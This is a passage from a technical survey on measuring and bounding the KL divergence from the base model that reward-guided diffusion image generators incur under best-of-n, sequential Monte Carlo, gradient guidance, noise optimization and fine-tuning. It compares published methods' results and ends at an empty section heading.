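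For N = 4 particles and k = 20 resamplings, the upper bound on the divergence is 27.7 nats, while best-of-4 has a divergence of only 0.64. Best-of-4 can raise a defect from 1% of images to at most 3.9%, but after just four resamplings of four particles, the bound on the increase is a factor of 256, which would allow the defect in every image.

Real runs usually stay well below the ceiling. Resampling multiplies the density by N only where one particle has all the weight, and it changes almost nothing when the weights are nearly equal. After resampling, many particles are copies of the same parent, and the few denoising steps before the next resampling may not separate them enough for that resampling to have much effect, especially late in the run, when steps change only fine detail. Finally, the ceiling applies to the divergence over whole trajectories, and the divergence over finished images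 can be smaller.

The run's own weights give a tighter upper bound on the KL divergence of the returned images. For the image returned by each run, one finds its ancestor at each resampling and adds up ln(N·W), where W is that ancestor's normalized weight. The bound is the average of this sum over many runs.

This bound follows from comparing the run with a second process that picks the returned image's ancestors uniformly at random instead of by weight, but is otherwise identical. The second process returns an ordinary base sample. The log-ratio between the two processes is the sum above, so by the data processing inequality, the divergence between their returned images is at most the average of that sum. The argument assumes that each particle draws its parent independently.

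Suppose four particles have normalized weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An ancestor with a weight of 0.4 contributes ln 1.6, or 0.47 nats, and one with a weight of 0.1 contributes −0.92. The weighted average is about 0.11 nats, so 20 resamplings with similar weights would add up to roughly 2 nats. The general ceiling is 20 ln 4, or 27.7 nats, because no term can exceed ln N.

If resampling happens only at the end, the average of the bound is Σ W ln(N·W), the same expression as the estimate from base images. This value can be far below the tilted distribution's divergence, but on average it is a valid upper bound on the divergence of the softened best-of-n that picks from the pool.

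Beirami and colleagues prove a related bound for blockwise best-of-n, which they describe for both language models and denoising. This method draws n continuations of a partial result, keeps the best, and repeats from there. Each block is a separate best-of-n choice, so the divergence is at most the number of blocks times (ln n − (n−1)/n). For 20 blocks with n = 4, this gives 12.7 nats.

SMC becomes blockwise best-of-n when α is so small that the leading particle takes all the weight at every stage. All N particles then restart from the same state, and the 12.7-nat bound applies. With more even weights, the particles descend from different parents, and the proof of the bound no longer applies.

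### Guided proposals and the DAS algorithm

Base-model proposals waste particles when high rewards are rare, so many SMC methods use gradient guidance in their proposals. The Nᵏ cap then no longer holds, because the candidates don't come from the base model. Guidance can shift a step to states that the base model would almost never produce, and limiting N or k does not limit the size of the shift, so even a single particle can move arbitrarily far without any selection.

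DAS combines guided proposals with tempering, which replaces the reward r with λr and raises λ from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. At each noise level, the intermediate target is the base model's distribution of noisy images times exp(λr̂/α), where r̂ is the reward of the predicted final image. After j steps, λ is (1 + γ)ʲ − 1, capped at 1. With the default γ of 0.008, λ reaches 1 after about 90 of the 100 steps.

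Each step of the algorithm has three parts.

1. **Proposal.** If the base model's step has mean μ and variance σ_t², DAS draws the next state from a normal distribution with mean μ + σ_t²(λ/α)∇r̂ and the same variance.
2. **Weight.** With x as the current state, x′ as the new one and λ′ as the new strength, the particle's weight is multiplied by [p_base(x′|x)/m(x′|x)] · exp[(λ′r̂(x′) − λr̂(x))/α], where m is the guided proposal.
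3. **Resampling.** DAS resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, which preserves variety among the particles.

The first factor of the weight corrects for guidance by penalizing states that it made too common. Without this factor, the run would approximate a different distribution. *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that FK-Steering's weights contain only the change in reward. The paper computes the correction from the guidance and the random noise of each step, and avoids the second derivatives of the reward that some earlier methods needed.

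The correction factor also extends the previous section's bound to guided runs. For each denoising step in the returned image's ancestry, one adds ln[m(x′|x)/p_base(x′|x)] to the ln(N·W) terms. DAS already computes both quantities. The extra terms have no upper limit, so calculating the sum requires measurements from the runs, not just N and k.

Kim and colleagues prove that weighted averages over DAS particles converge to averages under the tilted distribution as the number of particles N grows. They also show that tempering can only lower their upper bound on the sampling error. Neither result describes a run with 16 particles, the default in their experiments.

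### What tempering changes

The tempering ablation shows how much the sampler's behavior with a finite number of particles matters. Kim and colleagues optimized the aesthetic score with 1 to 32 particles and used ImageReward as the held-out reward. Without tempering, the images were overoptimized even with 32 particles, and ImageReward was low. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles gave high scores on both rewards. Two fixed tempering schedules and one that adapted to the effective sample size all worked. Tempering also kept the noisy images closer to those the model was trained on.

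At a given α, all these runs share the same final target and therefore the same value of E[r]/α − ln Z, so this formula cannot distinguish the overoptimized runs from the good ones. Poor image predictions early in denoising probably cause the overoptimization. In a two-dimensional test in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025), predictions at the highest noise levels were essentially random. Strong guidance at that stage follows prediction errors, and a few particles cannot supply enough alternatives to correct them.

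Kim and colleagues also increased the number of particles to 128, using PickScore as the proxy reward and HPSv2 as the held-out reward. With equal compute, DAS scored higher on both rewards than best-of-n and untempered SMC with base-model proposals. These scores are only weak evidence of image quality, because PickScore and HPSv2 may share faults.

Tempering did not help as consistently in a later comparison. Oh and colleagues tested DAS against twisted diffusion sampling (TDS), which uses the same kind of guided proposals without tempering, on FLUX.1-schnell. In a task that required objects at given positions, DAS had a lower proxy reward than TDS (0.297 against 0.352) and a slightly higher held-out ImageReward (0.872 against 0.827). In a counting task, DAS reduced the average error from 2.08 to 1.79 objects, but ImageReward fell from −0.24 to −0.33. These tests used only 50 and 60 prompts.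 FLUX.1-schnell also needs few denoising steps, which limits how gradual the tempering can be.

### Sampling from the tilted distribution or keeping the best particle

SMC approximates the tilted distribution only if the returned image is drawn at random from the particles according to their final weights. Many applications need one good image, so they return the particle with the highest reward instead. This adds a round of best-of-n, which raises the upper bound on the divergence from k·ln N to (k+1)·ln N when the proposals come from the base model.

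Returning the best of four particles can increase the divergence by much more than the 0.64 nats of best-of-4. Suppose that base scores are normal with standard deviation σ, α = σ/2, and the four particles are independent samples from the tilted distribution. A particle chosen at random has an average gain of 2σ and a divergence of 2.0 nats, while the best of the four has an average gain of 3.03σ and a divergence of 4.7 nats. Reporting 2.0 nats for the best particle would understate its divergence by more than half. In real runs, particles share ancestors and resemble each other, so the extra gain and the extra divergence are usually both smaller.

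Jain and colleagues propose two algorithms that differ in this way. Diffusion Tree Sampling (DTS) draws from the tilted distribution, and its greedy variant, DTS*, searches for the highest reward. Both store denoising trajectories as a tree. In each round, they follow promising branches, use the base model to add a new branch, and complete an image. They then use the image's reward to update the estimated values of all the noisy states that led to it, so later rounds can correct early choices using the rewards of finished images instead of predicted images.

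DTS converges to the tilted distribution as the number of rounds grows. On small class-conditional image tasks, it matched the Fréchet inception distance of the best competing method with up to ten times less computation. In text-to-image generation, DTS* matched the reward of best-of-n with up to five times less computation. Using less computation does not necessarily reduce divergence, because the images DTS* produces are not independent draws.

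### Learned proposals and better starting noise

Wang, Yang and colleagues try to improve the proposals so that resampling has little to correct. Their method, TRI-TSMC, learns a twisting function, which estimates the future reward from a noisy state and shifts the next step accordingly. With a perfect twisting function, all particles would have equal weights and each would be an exact sample from the tilted distribution, so the method's divergence would be E[r]/α − ln Z.

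TRI-TSMC learns the function in rounds and limits the KL divergence of each update from the previous round's trajectories, not from the base model. Several small updates can add up to a large divergence from the base model, and adding the limits for each round does not bound it, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

The experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used ImageReward as the proxy reward and GenEval and HPS as checks. TRI-TSMC ran two rounds of four particles, for a total of eight trajectories, the same number as in the larger best-of-n and FK-Steering runs. The last column uses the best-of-n formula and the upper bound for five resamplings plus a final choice of the best particle.

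| Method | Particles | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS | Upper limit on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.233 | 0.428 | 0.246 | 0 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.267 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 | 1.20 |
| FK-Steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.261 | 8.3 |
| FK-Steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 | 12.5 |
| TRI-TSMC | 4 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 | None from N and k |

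TRI-TSMC has the highest proxy reward, but best-of-8 does better on both checks. FK-Steering scores lower than best-of-n on every measure at the same number of particles, although its ceiling is about ten times as high. So repeated selection brought no benefit in this setting. The HPS comparison needs some caution, because Wang, Yang and colleagues report the best score among the particles for HPS as well as for ImageReward. If they picked the best HPS value separately from the best ImageReward value, the HPS column favors methods with more particles or more varied particles.

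Oh and colleagues instead change the starting noise. They consider a reward that only a small fraction ε of starting noises is predicted to satisfy. If the reward gap is large relative to α, the divergence between the ideal starting distribution and ordinary noise grows at least in proportion to ln(1/ε). If one noise in a thousand qualifies, ln(1/ε) is 6.9. A few particles will then probably include no suitable noise, and later tempering cannot fully compensate.

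The PATHS method uses four Markov chains to search for starting noises. Each chain makes small random changes to its noise and accepts or rejects them according to the predicted reward. Some chains weaken the reward to explore more widely. The chains periodically swap states, which passes promising noises to the chain that uses the full reward. SMC then continues from these noises. Every method in the comparison had the same budget of 1,000 reward evaluations.

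PATHS had the best overall proxy and held-out scores in both tasks. In the positioning task, it raised the proxy reward to 0.376 and ImageReward to 0.949. In the counting task, it reduced the average error to 1.34 objects and raised ImageReward to 0.24. The gains came mainly from complex prompts. On simple counting prompts, PATHS had a larger error (0.96 objects) than the Ψ-Sampler (0.64 objects), an earlier method that runs its chains without swaps.

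The better starting noises also add divergence that a count of resamplings misses. Even if all later steps used base-model proposals, k·ln N would not bound the total divergence, because the particles would not start from the base model's noise distribution. Oh and colleagues do not report the divergence of the finished images. Their held-out scores suggest that moving further from the base model can improve images when the base model rarely satisfies the prompt.

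## Estimating the divergence of gradient guidance and noise optimization

Gradient guidance without resampling makes each image from a single trajectory, so its divergence cannot be calculated from a number of samples or particles. If the sampler is stochastic, the guidance added at each step gives an upper bound on the divergence. No such bound applies to noise optimization, which changes the random numbers that go into the denoising steps but not the steps themselves.

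### The path-divergence formula

Over a short time dt, a noisy sampler moves the current noisy image by b·dt and adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ²dt. The vector b is the base model's drift, which comes from its network. Guidance adds a second movement, g·dt. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, give the KL divergence between the guided trajectories and the base trajectories as

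KL = ½ ∫ E[‖g‖²/σ²] dt.

Time t runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. ‖g‖² is the squared length of the guidance vector, summed over every number in the noisy image, and σ² is the noise variance per unit of time. E is an average over the guided sampler's trajectories. The formula assumes that the guided and base samplers start from the same noise distribution and that the integral is finite.

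The noise variance is in the denominator because a guidance push much smaller than the random movement at the same moment barely changes which trajectories are probable.

Samplers take finite steps, so the integral becomes the sum of ‖μ_new − μ_base‖²/(2σ²) from the background section, where σ² is the noise variance of the whole step. At each step, the program computes the mean with and without guidance, adds the resulting term to a running total, and continues from the guided state. The average total over many runs estimates the path divergence. This takes no extra network evaluations because guidance already uses the base model's prediction.

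*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) gives the guided step for DDPM, a standard noisy sampler. If the step's noise has variance β, guidance of strength w along a gradient v moves the mean by βwv/√(1−β). This therefore adds βw²‖v‖²/(2(1−β)) nats to the divergence.

The total divergence can grow quickly because images have many dimensions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a 512-by-512 image with 16,384 numbers. Guidance that shifts each number by only 1% of the noise's standard deviation at every step adds 0.82 nats per step, or 41 nats over 50 steps.

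Some methods rescale the gradient to unit length. If such a method shifts the mean by cσ² along the rescaled gradient, each step adds c²σ²/2 nats to the path divergence. The total depends only on c and the noise schedule, not on the reward or the image, so it is an implicit KL budget like that of best-of-n.

The base mean, μ_base, must include everything the base model normally uses. Most text-to-image generators already apply classifier-free guidance, which adds a shift to strengthen the prompt's influence. If μ_base leaves this out, the shift is wrongly attributed to the reward. If the sampler estimates g from a few random predictions, the random error makes ‖g‖² larger on average, so the total is still an upper bound on the divergence but overstates it.

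### Why the total is an upper bound

By the data processing inequality, the path divergence is at least as large as the image divergence. The difference is the average divergence between guided and base trajectories that end in the same image. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (Berner, Richter and Ullrich, 2022) derives a split of this kind by separating one end of a trajectory from the rest.

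The gap is zero if guidance changes how often each image appears but not the paths the sampler takes to it. Exact guidance toward the reward-tilted distribution has this property if the sampler adds enough noise to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. Approximate guidance generally changes the paths too, so part of its path divergence comes from reaching ordinary images in unusual ways.

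### Deterministic samplers

The formula gives no usable bound for a deterministic sampler, because any guidance makes its path divergence infinite. Measuring the image divergence directly would require the density of each finished image under both samplers. For the guided sampler, computing that density means tracking how guidance compresses or spreads nearby trajectories, which involves second derivatives of the reward.

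Equations for deterministic guidance often contain a σ that can be mistaken for the noise level in the path-divergence formula. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) studies a sampler whose guidance term is ½σ² times a gradient. The sampler adds no noise, and σ only sets the size of the guidance. When the guidance is approximate, putting this σ into the formula gives a number that does not bound the divergence of the sampler's output.

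One solution is to convert the flow model to a noisy sampler, as Flow-GRPO does, and guide that instead. The evaluated images must then also come from the noisy sampler, because approximate guidance can give the two samplers different output distributions.

### How estimated guidance goes too far

Exact guidance follows the gradient of ln h(x), where h(x) is the average of exp(λr) over all the images that the base model might still produce from the current noisy state x. Dandapanthula and Boffi's λ is 1/α in the notation used so far and is unrelated to the tempering factor in DAS.

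Computing h exactly is impractical, so samplers use a plug-in estimate. They predict k finished images, average exp(λr) over them and differentiate the logarithm of the average. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the guidance is λ times the gradient of the predicted image's reward. Exact guidance is weaker when the possible outcomes still vary widely, because some of them will score well without help. The one-particle estimate omits this reduction because it treats the predicted image as certain.

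Dandapanthula and Boffi derive an exact solution for a normal base distribution and a quadratic reward. Suppose the "image" is a single number x, the base distribution is a standard normal, the reward is −(x−1)² and λ = 1. Exact tilting gives a normal distribution with mean 2λ/(1+2λ) = 0.67 and variance 1/(1+2λ) = 0.33. The one-particle estimate in their deterministic sampler gives mean √(πλ)·e^(−λ)·erfi(√λ) = 1.08 and variance e^(−2λ) = 0.14, where erfi is the imaginary error function. This mean overshoots x = 1, where the reward is highest.

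| Method | λ | Mean | Variance | Expected reward | KL of the output (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Exact tilt | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.444 | 0.44 |
| One particle, deterministic sampler | 1 | 1.08 | 0.14 | −0.141 | 1.15 |
| Exact tilt with the same reward | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.13 | −0.141 | 0.98 |
| One particle, noisy sampler | 1 | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.264 | 0.70 |

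Most of the extra divergence in the third row comes from optimizing more strongly than λ = 1 specifies. An exact tilt with the same reward would have a divergence of 0.98 nats. The remaining 0.17 nats don't increase the reward. This excess grows with λ because the one-particle variance shrinks exponentially. At λ = 3, it is 0.0025, compared with 0.14 for the exact tilt.

The last row applies the same guidance in a noisy sampler. The predicted final value drifts toward 1 at a rate of twice its distance from 1, and receives noise of total variance 1 over the run. The final value therefore has mean 1 − e^(−2) and variance (1 − e^(−4))/4. The guidance is still stronger than exact tilting at λ = 1, but the mean no longer overshoots. The path divergence is 0.87 nats and the image divergence is 0.70 nats, so using the path divergence as an upper bound gives a value about a quarter too high.

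A theorem by Takakura and colleagues confirms the 0.87. They propose steepest guidance, which follows the gradient of the expected reward because that direction improves the objective fastest at each moment. The one-particle plug-in estimate has this direction on average. For a noisy sampler, they prove that the path divergence of steepest guidance is λ/2 times the gain in expected reward. The gain here is 2 − 0.264 = 1.74, and half of that is 0.87. The theorem is a quick way to check a divergence summed step by step, as long as the guidance is the gradient of the expected reward, without rescaling.

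One-particle guidance is a good estimate of the direction of steepest improvement, but its bias makes it a poor estimate of the direction toward the tilted distribution. Takakura and colleagues note that this bias disappears for a linear reward on a normal distribution, because the gradient is then the same for every prediction.

### More particles or weaker early guidance

Using more predicted images helps only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, in the Gaussian case with a quadratic reward, the outcome with k particles can differ from the one-particle outcome by at most √(log k) times a constant that does not depend on the dimension. Doubling the largest possible correction therefore requires raising k to the fourth power, for instance from 8 to 4,096. This limit matters most when the reward's best point is far from the images the model would produce without guidance, because the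 guidance error grows in proportion to that distance.

Reward damping corrects the bias by reducing λ while the outcome is uncertain:

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λv_t), with v_t = s²(1−t)²/[(1−t)² + t²s²].

Here s² is the variance of the base distribution and v_t is the variance that remains in the finished image once the state at time t is known. In the example above, λ_t starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 at the midpoint and ends at 1. If the base distribution is normal with equal variance in every direction, this schedule reproduces the tilt exactly with a single particle and no extra computation. Real images have no single variance, so s must be tuned.

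Damping does not fix every kind of guidance. Flow map reward guidance differentiates the reward through the deterministic path from the current state to the finished image. In the one-number example with λ = 1, it gives a mean of 0.96, a variance of 0.002 and a divergence of 3.1 nats. An exact tilt with the same expected reward has a divergence of 2.8 nats. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no schedule for λ can make this method match the tilted distribution.

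They also tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured the brightness of a circle in the top right corner relative to the rest of the picture. Ordinary guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder the prompt had requested, while damped guidance kept the welder and still reached a high reward. A second reward measured how blue the picture was. Ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance left the fur orange and turned the fox's sweater and the background blue. With ImageReward as the proxy, ordinary guidance left out an archaeologist's brush and ignored a request for a split scene of a miner above and below ground.

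Dandapanthula and Boffi report that damping prevented such failures at least as well as eight particles, with an eighth of the computation per step. Their evidence is grids of four images per setting, without counts or human ratings. Damping also lowers the guidance strength. With the settings for the welder and the fox (λ = 100 and s = 0.1), the damped strength is 33 at the start and only 34 at the midpoint. The comparison included constant guidance at 100 and 50 but not at 33, so weaker guidance alone may explain part of the improvement. The sampler also rescaled each gradient to unit length, so λ = 100 does not correspond to a tilted distribution with α = 0.01.

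### Distant modes

A mode is a cluster of similar images, such as the sunsets or the daylight scenes in the harbor example. Guidance makes small changes to the current picture. If the sampler is heading for a daylight scene, nearly all its predictions are daylight scenes. Their gradients may tint the sky orange but carry little information about sunsets elsewhere in the distribution. Exact guidance would account for those sunsets, because they contribute to h(x) even when far away.

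Dandapanthula and Boffi prove an extreme version. They take two equally common, well-separated modes and a reward that is lower by R on the wrong side of zero. Exact tilting samples from the right side with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which approaches 1 as R grows. Plug-in guidance does so half the time for any finite number of particles, because the reward's gradient is zero on both sides. Best-of-n does so with probability 1 − 2^(−n), or 94% for n = 4. As in the coin example, its divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

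The proof depends on the flat reward. With a smooth bump centered in one half instead, guidance did favor the correct mode, and best-of-n added to the effect. An experiment on a checkerboard distribution, with a smooth bump near the center as the reward, shows an intermediate case. Exact tilting gave a total variance of 0.46, while one-particle guidance gave 1.93 and eight-particle guidance 1.40, because many samples stayed in distant squares. So guidance can leave the whole distribution too wide while making each mode too narrow.

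In a test on FLUX.1-dev, a vision-language model judged whether a diner's neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". The table shows the average probability it gave to "yes" over 20 images per row.

| Sampler | n = 1 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guided, one particle | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guided, eight particles | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guided, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

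Selection accounts for nearly all the improvement. Best-of-16 without guidance has a divergence of 1.84 nats and comes within 0.01 of the best result, a difference smaller than the margin of error. In the guided rows, guidance adds divergence that nobody measured, and it can't be calculated with the path formula because the sampler was deterministic.

For best-of-n over images from a noisy guided sampler, the divergence from the base sampler is at most ln n − (n−1)/n plus the average log-ratio of guided to base step densities along the winning trajectories. The usual sum of ‖μ_new − μ_base‖²/(2σ²) cannot replace this average log-ratio, because selection also favors particular values of the random noise.

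### When guidance achieves too little

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that three guidance methods (DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD) preserved diversity and held-out scores but failed to raise the target reward effectively. They tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic score and PickScore as targets. Approximate guidance also ended with low rewards in two-dimensional mixtures of normal distributions. They blame errors in the early predictions of the finished image.

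The two findings are compatible because they come from comparing guidance with different standards. Dandapanthula and Boffi's theory compares it with exact tilting at the same λ and assumes that the predicted images come from the correct distribution. Kim and colleagues compare its reward with that of other methods, using real reward models and poor predictions. Guidance can push too hard and still raise the reward only slightly if it pushes in the wrong direction. In the diner experiment, strong one-particle guidance even lowered its target reward from 0.781 to 0.626.

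The type of reward probably matters too. Average blueness has a similar gradient on a blurred prediction and a finished image, so guidance can exploit it early in sampling, but an aesthetic or preference score depends on details that early predictions lack. If the best images lie in another mode, guidance may improve the current image without reaching them.

Even in the one-number example, a change in the noise schedule turns overshooting into undershooting. The closed form above assumes enough noise to make the final value independent of the starting noise. This requires unlimited noise near t = 0, so practical samplers often use less. If the squared correlation between the starting noise and the final value is 0.5, Dandapanthula and Boffi's general formula gives the one-particle estimate a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.37. The expected reward is then −0.67, worse than the exact tilt's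 −0.44 at the same λ.

This means that a low reward is not evidence of a small divergence, though it does not identify the main cause of the low rewards in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

### Noise optimization has no fixed budget

Direct noise optimization (DNO) adjusts the sampler's random noise to increase the image's reward, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It adjusts both the starting noise and the noise added at every denoising step. After drawing this noise as usual, DNO repeatedly generates an image, differentiates the reward through the denoising steps back to the noise, and moves the noise in the direction of higher reward.

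If noise optimization runs long enough, many starting points can lead to the same high-scoring image. A distribution concentrated on a single image has infinite KL divergence from a continuous base distribution. The divergence therefore depends on the number of updates, their size and the shape of the reward, and it has no upper limit like the one n sets for best-of-n.

The one-number example shows how this happens. Suppose the image equals the noise, the reward is again −(x−1)², and each update moves x by 0.1 times the gradient. Every update then reduces the distance to 1 by a fifth. After 5 updates, the expected reward is −0.21 and the divergence is 0.90 nats. After 10 updates, the reward is −0.02 and the divergence is 2.1 nats. After 50, the reward is practically zero and the divergence is 11.2 nats. The last 40 updates raise the reward by 0.02 and the divergence by 9 nats, and each further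 update would add 0.22 nats. For a real image generator, the same calculation would require computing the determinant of an enormous matrix at every update.

DNO penalizes noise that looks improbable under a Gaussian distribution, to try to prevent extreme results. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that no restriction on the noise is sufficient. It shows that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce a very different image, and proves that, for a simple linear sampler, two nearby noise vectors can lead to image distributions with an arbitrarily large KL divergence between them.

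The proof concerns the distance between two noise vectors and does not cover restrictions on the distribution of the noise. If the optimized noise, taken over many runs, had a KL divergence of d nats from ordinary noise, the data processing inequality would limit the image divergence to d nats. Checking one vector at a time cannot establish such a limit, because a thousand runs could all end at the same typical vector.

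### MIRA's estimate of image drift

MIRA adds a penalty meant to keep the images themselves close to what the base model would have produced. The penalty targets the KL divergence between the distribution of images given the optimized noise z and the distribution given the original noise z₀. The average of this divergence over runs would be an upper bound on the divergence from the base model.

Zhai and colleagues cannot compute the divergence directly, so they replace it with the path divergence and approximate each denoising step using the model's score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy image. This gives the surrogate S₀ − S, where S is the sum of σ_t²‖s_t‖² over the steps of the optimized run, s_t is the score at step t, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. MIRA minimizes −r + β(S₀ − S), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

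The surrogate indicates drift but does not measure it in nats. Its estimate is sometimes negative, which a KL divergence cannot be. Zhai and colleagues attribute the negative values to sampling error, but the algorithm also departs from its derivation, which evaluates both scores along the same trajectories. The algorithm instead takes S₀ from the original run and keeps it fixed, so the penalty only discourages the optimized run's total squared score from falling. The penalty also loses its link to path divergence when the method optimizes the noise of every step, because nothing random is left in the sampler.

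The surrogate nevertheless separates the two methods as hoped. On 45 animal prompts with the aesthetic score as the reward, DNO's average drift grew throughout the optimization, while MIRA's stayed near zero. On a separate measure, CMMD, which compares sets of images through their CLIP vectors, the distance from 900 base images was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. The difference was also visible in the images when the reward was darkness. DNO produced almost completely black images and lost the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA kept it.

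People also preferred MIRA's images. In a study with 100 participants, MIRA won 80.30% of comparisons with DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when both optimized the aesthetic score. With HPSv2 as the reward, it won 55.75% of comparisons with DNO on the larger model SDXL and 63.35% with ReNO, another noise optimizer, on SDXL-Turbo.

But the methods had reached very different rewards. The base model's average aesthetic score was 5.37, MIRA's was 5.65 and DNO's was 9.04. MIRA made less than a tenth of DNO's gain, and any method that optimizes so little is likely to drift little. Best-of-50 reached 6.11 in about a third of MIRA's running time, with a known divergence of 2.93 nats.

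Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with search methods, giving each the same running time and using GPT-4o as the judge. For the aesthetic score, MIRA won 53.33% of comparisons with best-of-50 but only 37.78% of those with DAS. For darkness, it won 80.00% against best-of-50 and 77.78% against DAS. They instructed the judge to avoid oversaturated, oversharpened and completely black or white images, which favored a cautious method. The comparison with DNO would be more informative about MIRA's penalty if they had stopped DNO at an aesthetic score of 5.65, where its images may also have been close to the base model's.

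## Estimating and limiting the divergence of fine-tuning

The divergence of a fine-tuned model depends on the length of training, the size of the updates and how the network generalizes. Fine-tuning has no setting that fixes how far the output can move from the base model, as n does in best-of-n search, so the divergence can only be estimated from the trained model's denoising trajectories.

### How divergence grows during training

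DDPO and DPOK, two early policy-gradient methods, reinforce denoising steps according to the finished image's reward, much as Flow-GRPO does. Reward backpropagation, as in DRaFT and AlignProp, estimates the gradient of the same quantity, the average reward, if it covers the whole trajectory. The average reward has no term that involves the base model.

Suppose each image is represented by a single number, the base distribution is a standard normal, the reward is the number itself, and training can only shift the mean. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the mean is then always 1. With a step size of 0.1, k updates raise the average reward by 0.1k and bring the divergence to 0.005k² nats, which is 0.5 nats after 10 updates, 50 after 100 and 5,000 after 1,000. Doubling the number of updates doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence.

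The density cap of best-of-n does not apply to fine-tuning, because each round of training starts from the model the previous round produced. In each round, a model could draw four images per prompt, keep the best, and learn to reproduce the distribution of winners exactly. Its four candidates in the second round would then be best-of-4 winners, so the new winner would be distributed like the best of 16 base images. After ten rounds the model would match best-of-4¹⁰, with a divergence of 12.9 nats and a density cap of about a million, although each round compares only four images per prompt.

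Real training also adds divergence that doesn't increase the reward, because all prompts and denoising steps share the same weights. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on more than 100,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward. The model trained with DDPO ended up generating irrelevant images or noise. Its average score on the training prompts was 0.246, compared with 0.269 for the base model and 0.318 for their own method. They suspect that DDPO failed because it needs each prompt's average reward as a baseline, and it saw each prompt only about five times.

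Many policy-gradient methods clip the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one, so that there is no benefit to moving the ratio outside the range 1 ± ε. Clipping is meant to limit how far an update moves the model from its previous version. It does not limit the distance from the base model, and in Flow-GRPO it does not reliably limit the distance from the previous version either. *GRPO-Guard* found no clipped steps above 1 + ε, where clipping should restrain increases in the probability of well-rewarded steps. The ratios are biased downward because, for images drawn from the old model, the average log-ratio is minus the KL divergence between the old and new steps, so it cannot be positive.

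Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis that DRaFT and similar methods are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's gradient directly. Because the objective is shared, any such difference probably comes from the speed and precision of the updates, or from cutting the differentiation short.

### Adding up the divergence of each step

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, wanted to penalize the KL divergence between finished images, but could not compute it. They proved that it is at most a sum over denoising steps, provided that both models start from the same noise distribution:

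KL(images) ≤ Σ_t E[KL(new step‖base step)].

The path divergence is the sum over sampling steps of the same terms as for guidance, ‖μ_new − μ_base‖²/(2σ²), averaged over states that the fine-tuned model visits. To measure it, one generates images with the fine-tuned model and also runs the base model on every intermediate state, which takes an extra network evaluation per step. This is easy to set up with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, because switching the matrices off restores the base model.

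Because the bound can be loose, the sum can be large even when the finished images are close to the base distribution. Deng and colleagues show that the bound would be exact for the distribution that maximizes reward minus a penalty on path divergence. This distribution is the base model's trajectories reweighted by exp(r/α). The weight depends only on the finished image, so the path and image divergences are equal, as they are for best-of-n. An actual fine-tuned model must start from ordinary noise and take Gaussian steps, so it can only approximate this distribution.

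For flow models, Liu and colleagues write each term of the sum using the predicted velocities. In their notation, t runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, and a constant a sets the amount of noise in the sampler. With their noise schedule, the formula simplifies to

(Δt/2) · [(1−t)/t] · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ‖v_new − v_base‖².

The factor containing a is 2.25 for a = 1 and 101 for a = 0.1, so the same change in the network adds about 45 times as much to the divergence with the less noisy sampler. The factor (1−t)/t makes a change in velocity add 81 times as much at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Divergences from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the samplers match. Flow-GRPO trains with 10 denoising steps and makes its final images with 40, so a value logged during training does not measure the divergence of the final images.

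DPOK adds the sum to its training objective, but for efficiency it leaves out the gradient term for each step's effect on the states that later steps visit. Training therefore gives a step no credit for leading to states where the two models agree. The omission affects how well the penalty works, but the measured sum is still a valid bound.

### Penalty weights are not on a common scale

The weight β on a KL penalty often differs from the coefficient α in the KL-regularized objective. Flow-GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation s, so its β corresponds to α = βs. If PickScore has a standard deviation of 0.005 within a group, a weight of 0.04 means α = 0.0002. The penalty is weakest for prompts whose images score almost the same, where differences in score are mostly noise.

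Deng and colleagues' published code averages the log-ratio over 50 denoising steps instead of summing it, so a weight of 10 corresponds to α = 0.2. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) penalizes the squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions without dividing by the noise variance, so its penalty is not in nats.

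Even within one paper, a penalty weight that works for one model may not work for another. Jena and colleagues fine-tuned two models with DRaFT at eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. With PickScore as the reward, the larger model, SDXL, gave good images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

### The collapse lemma

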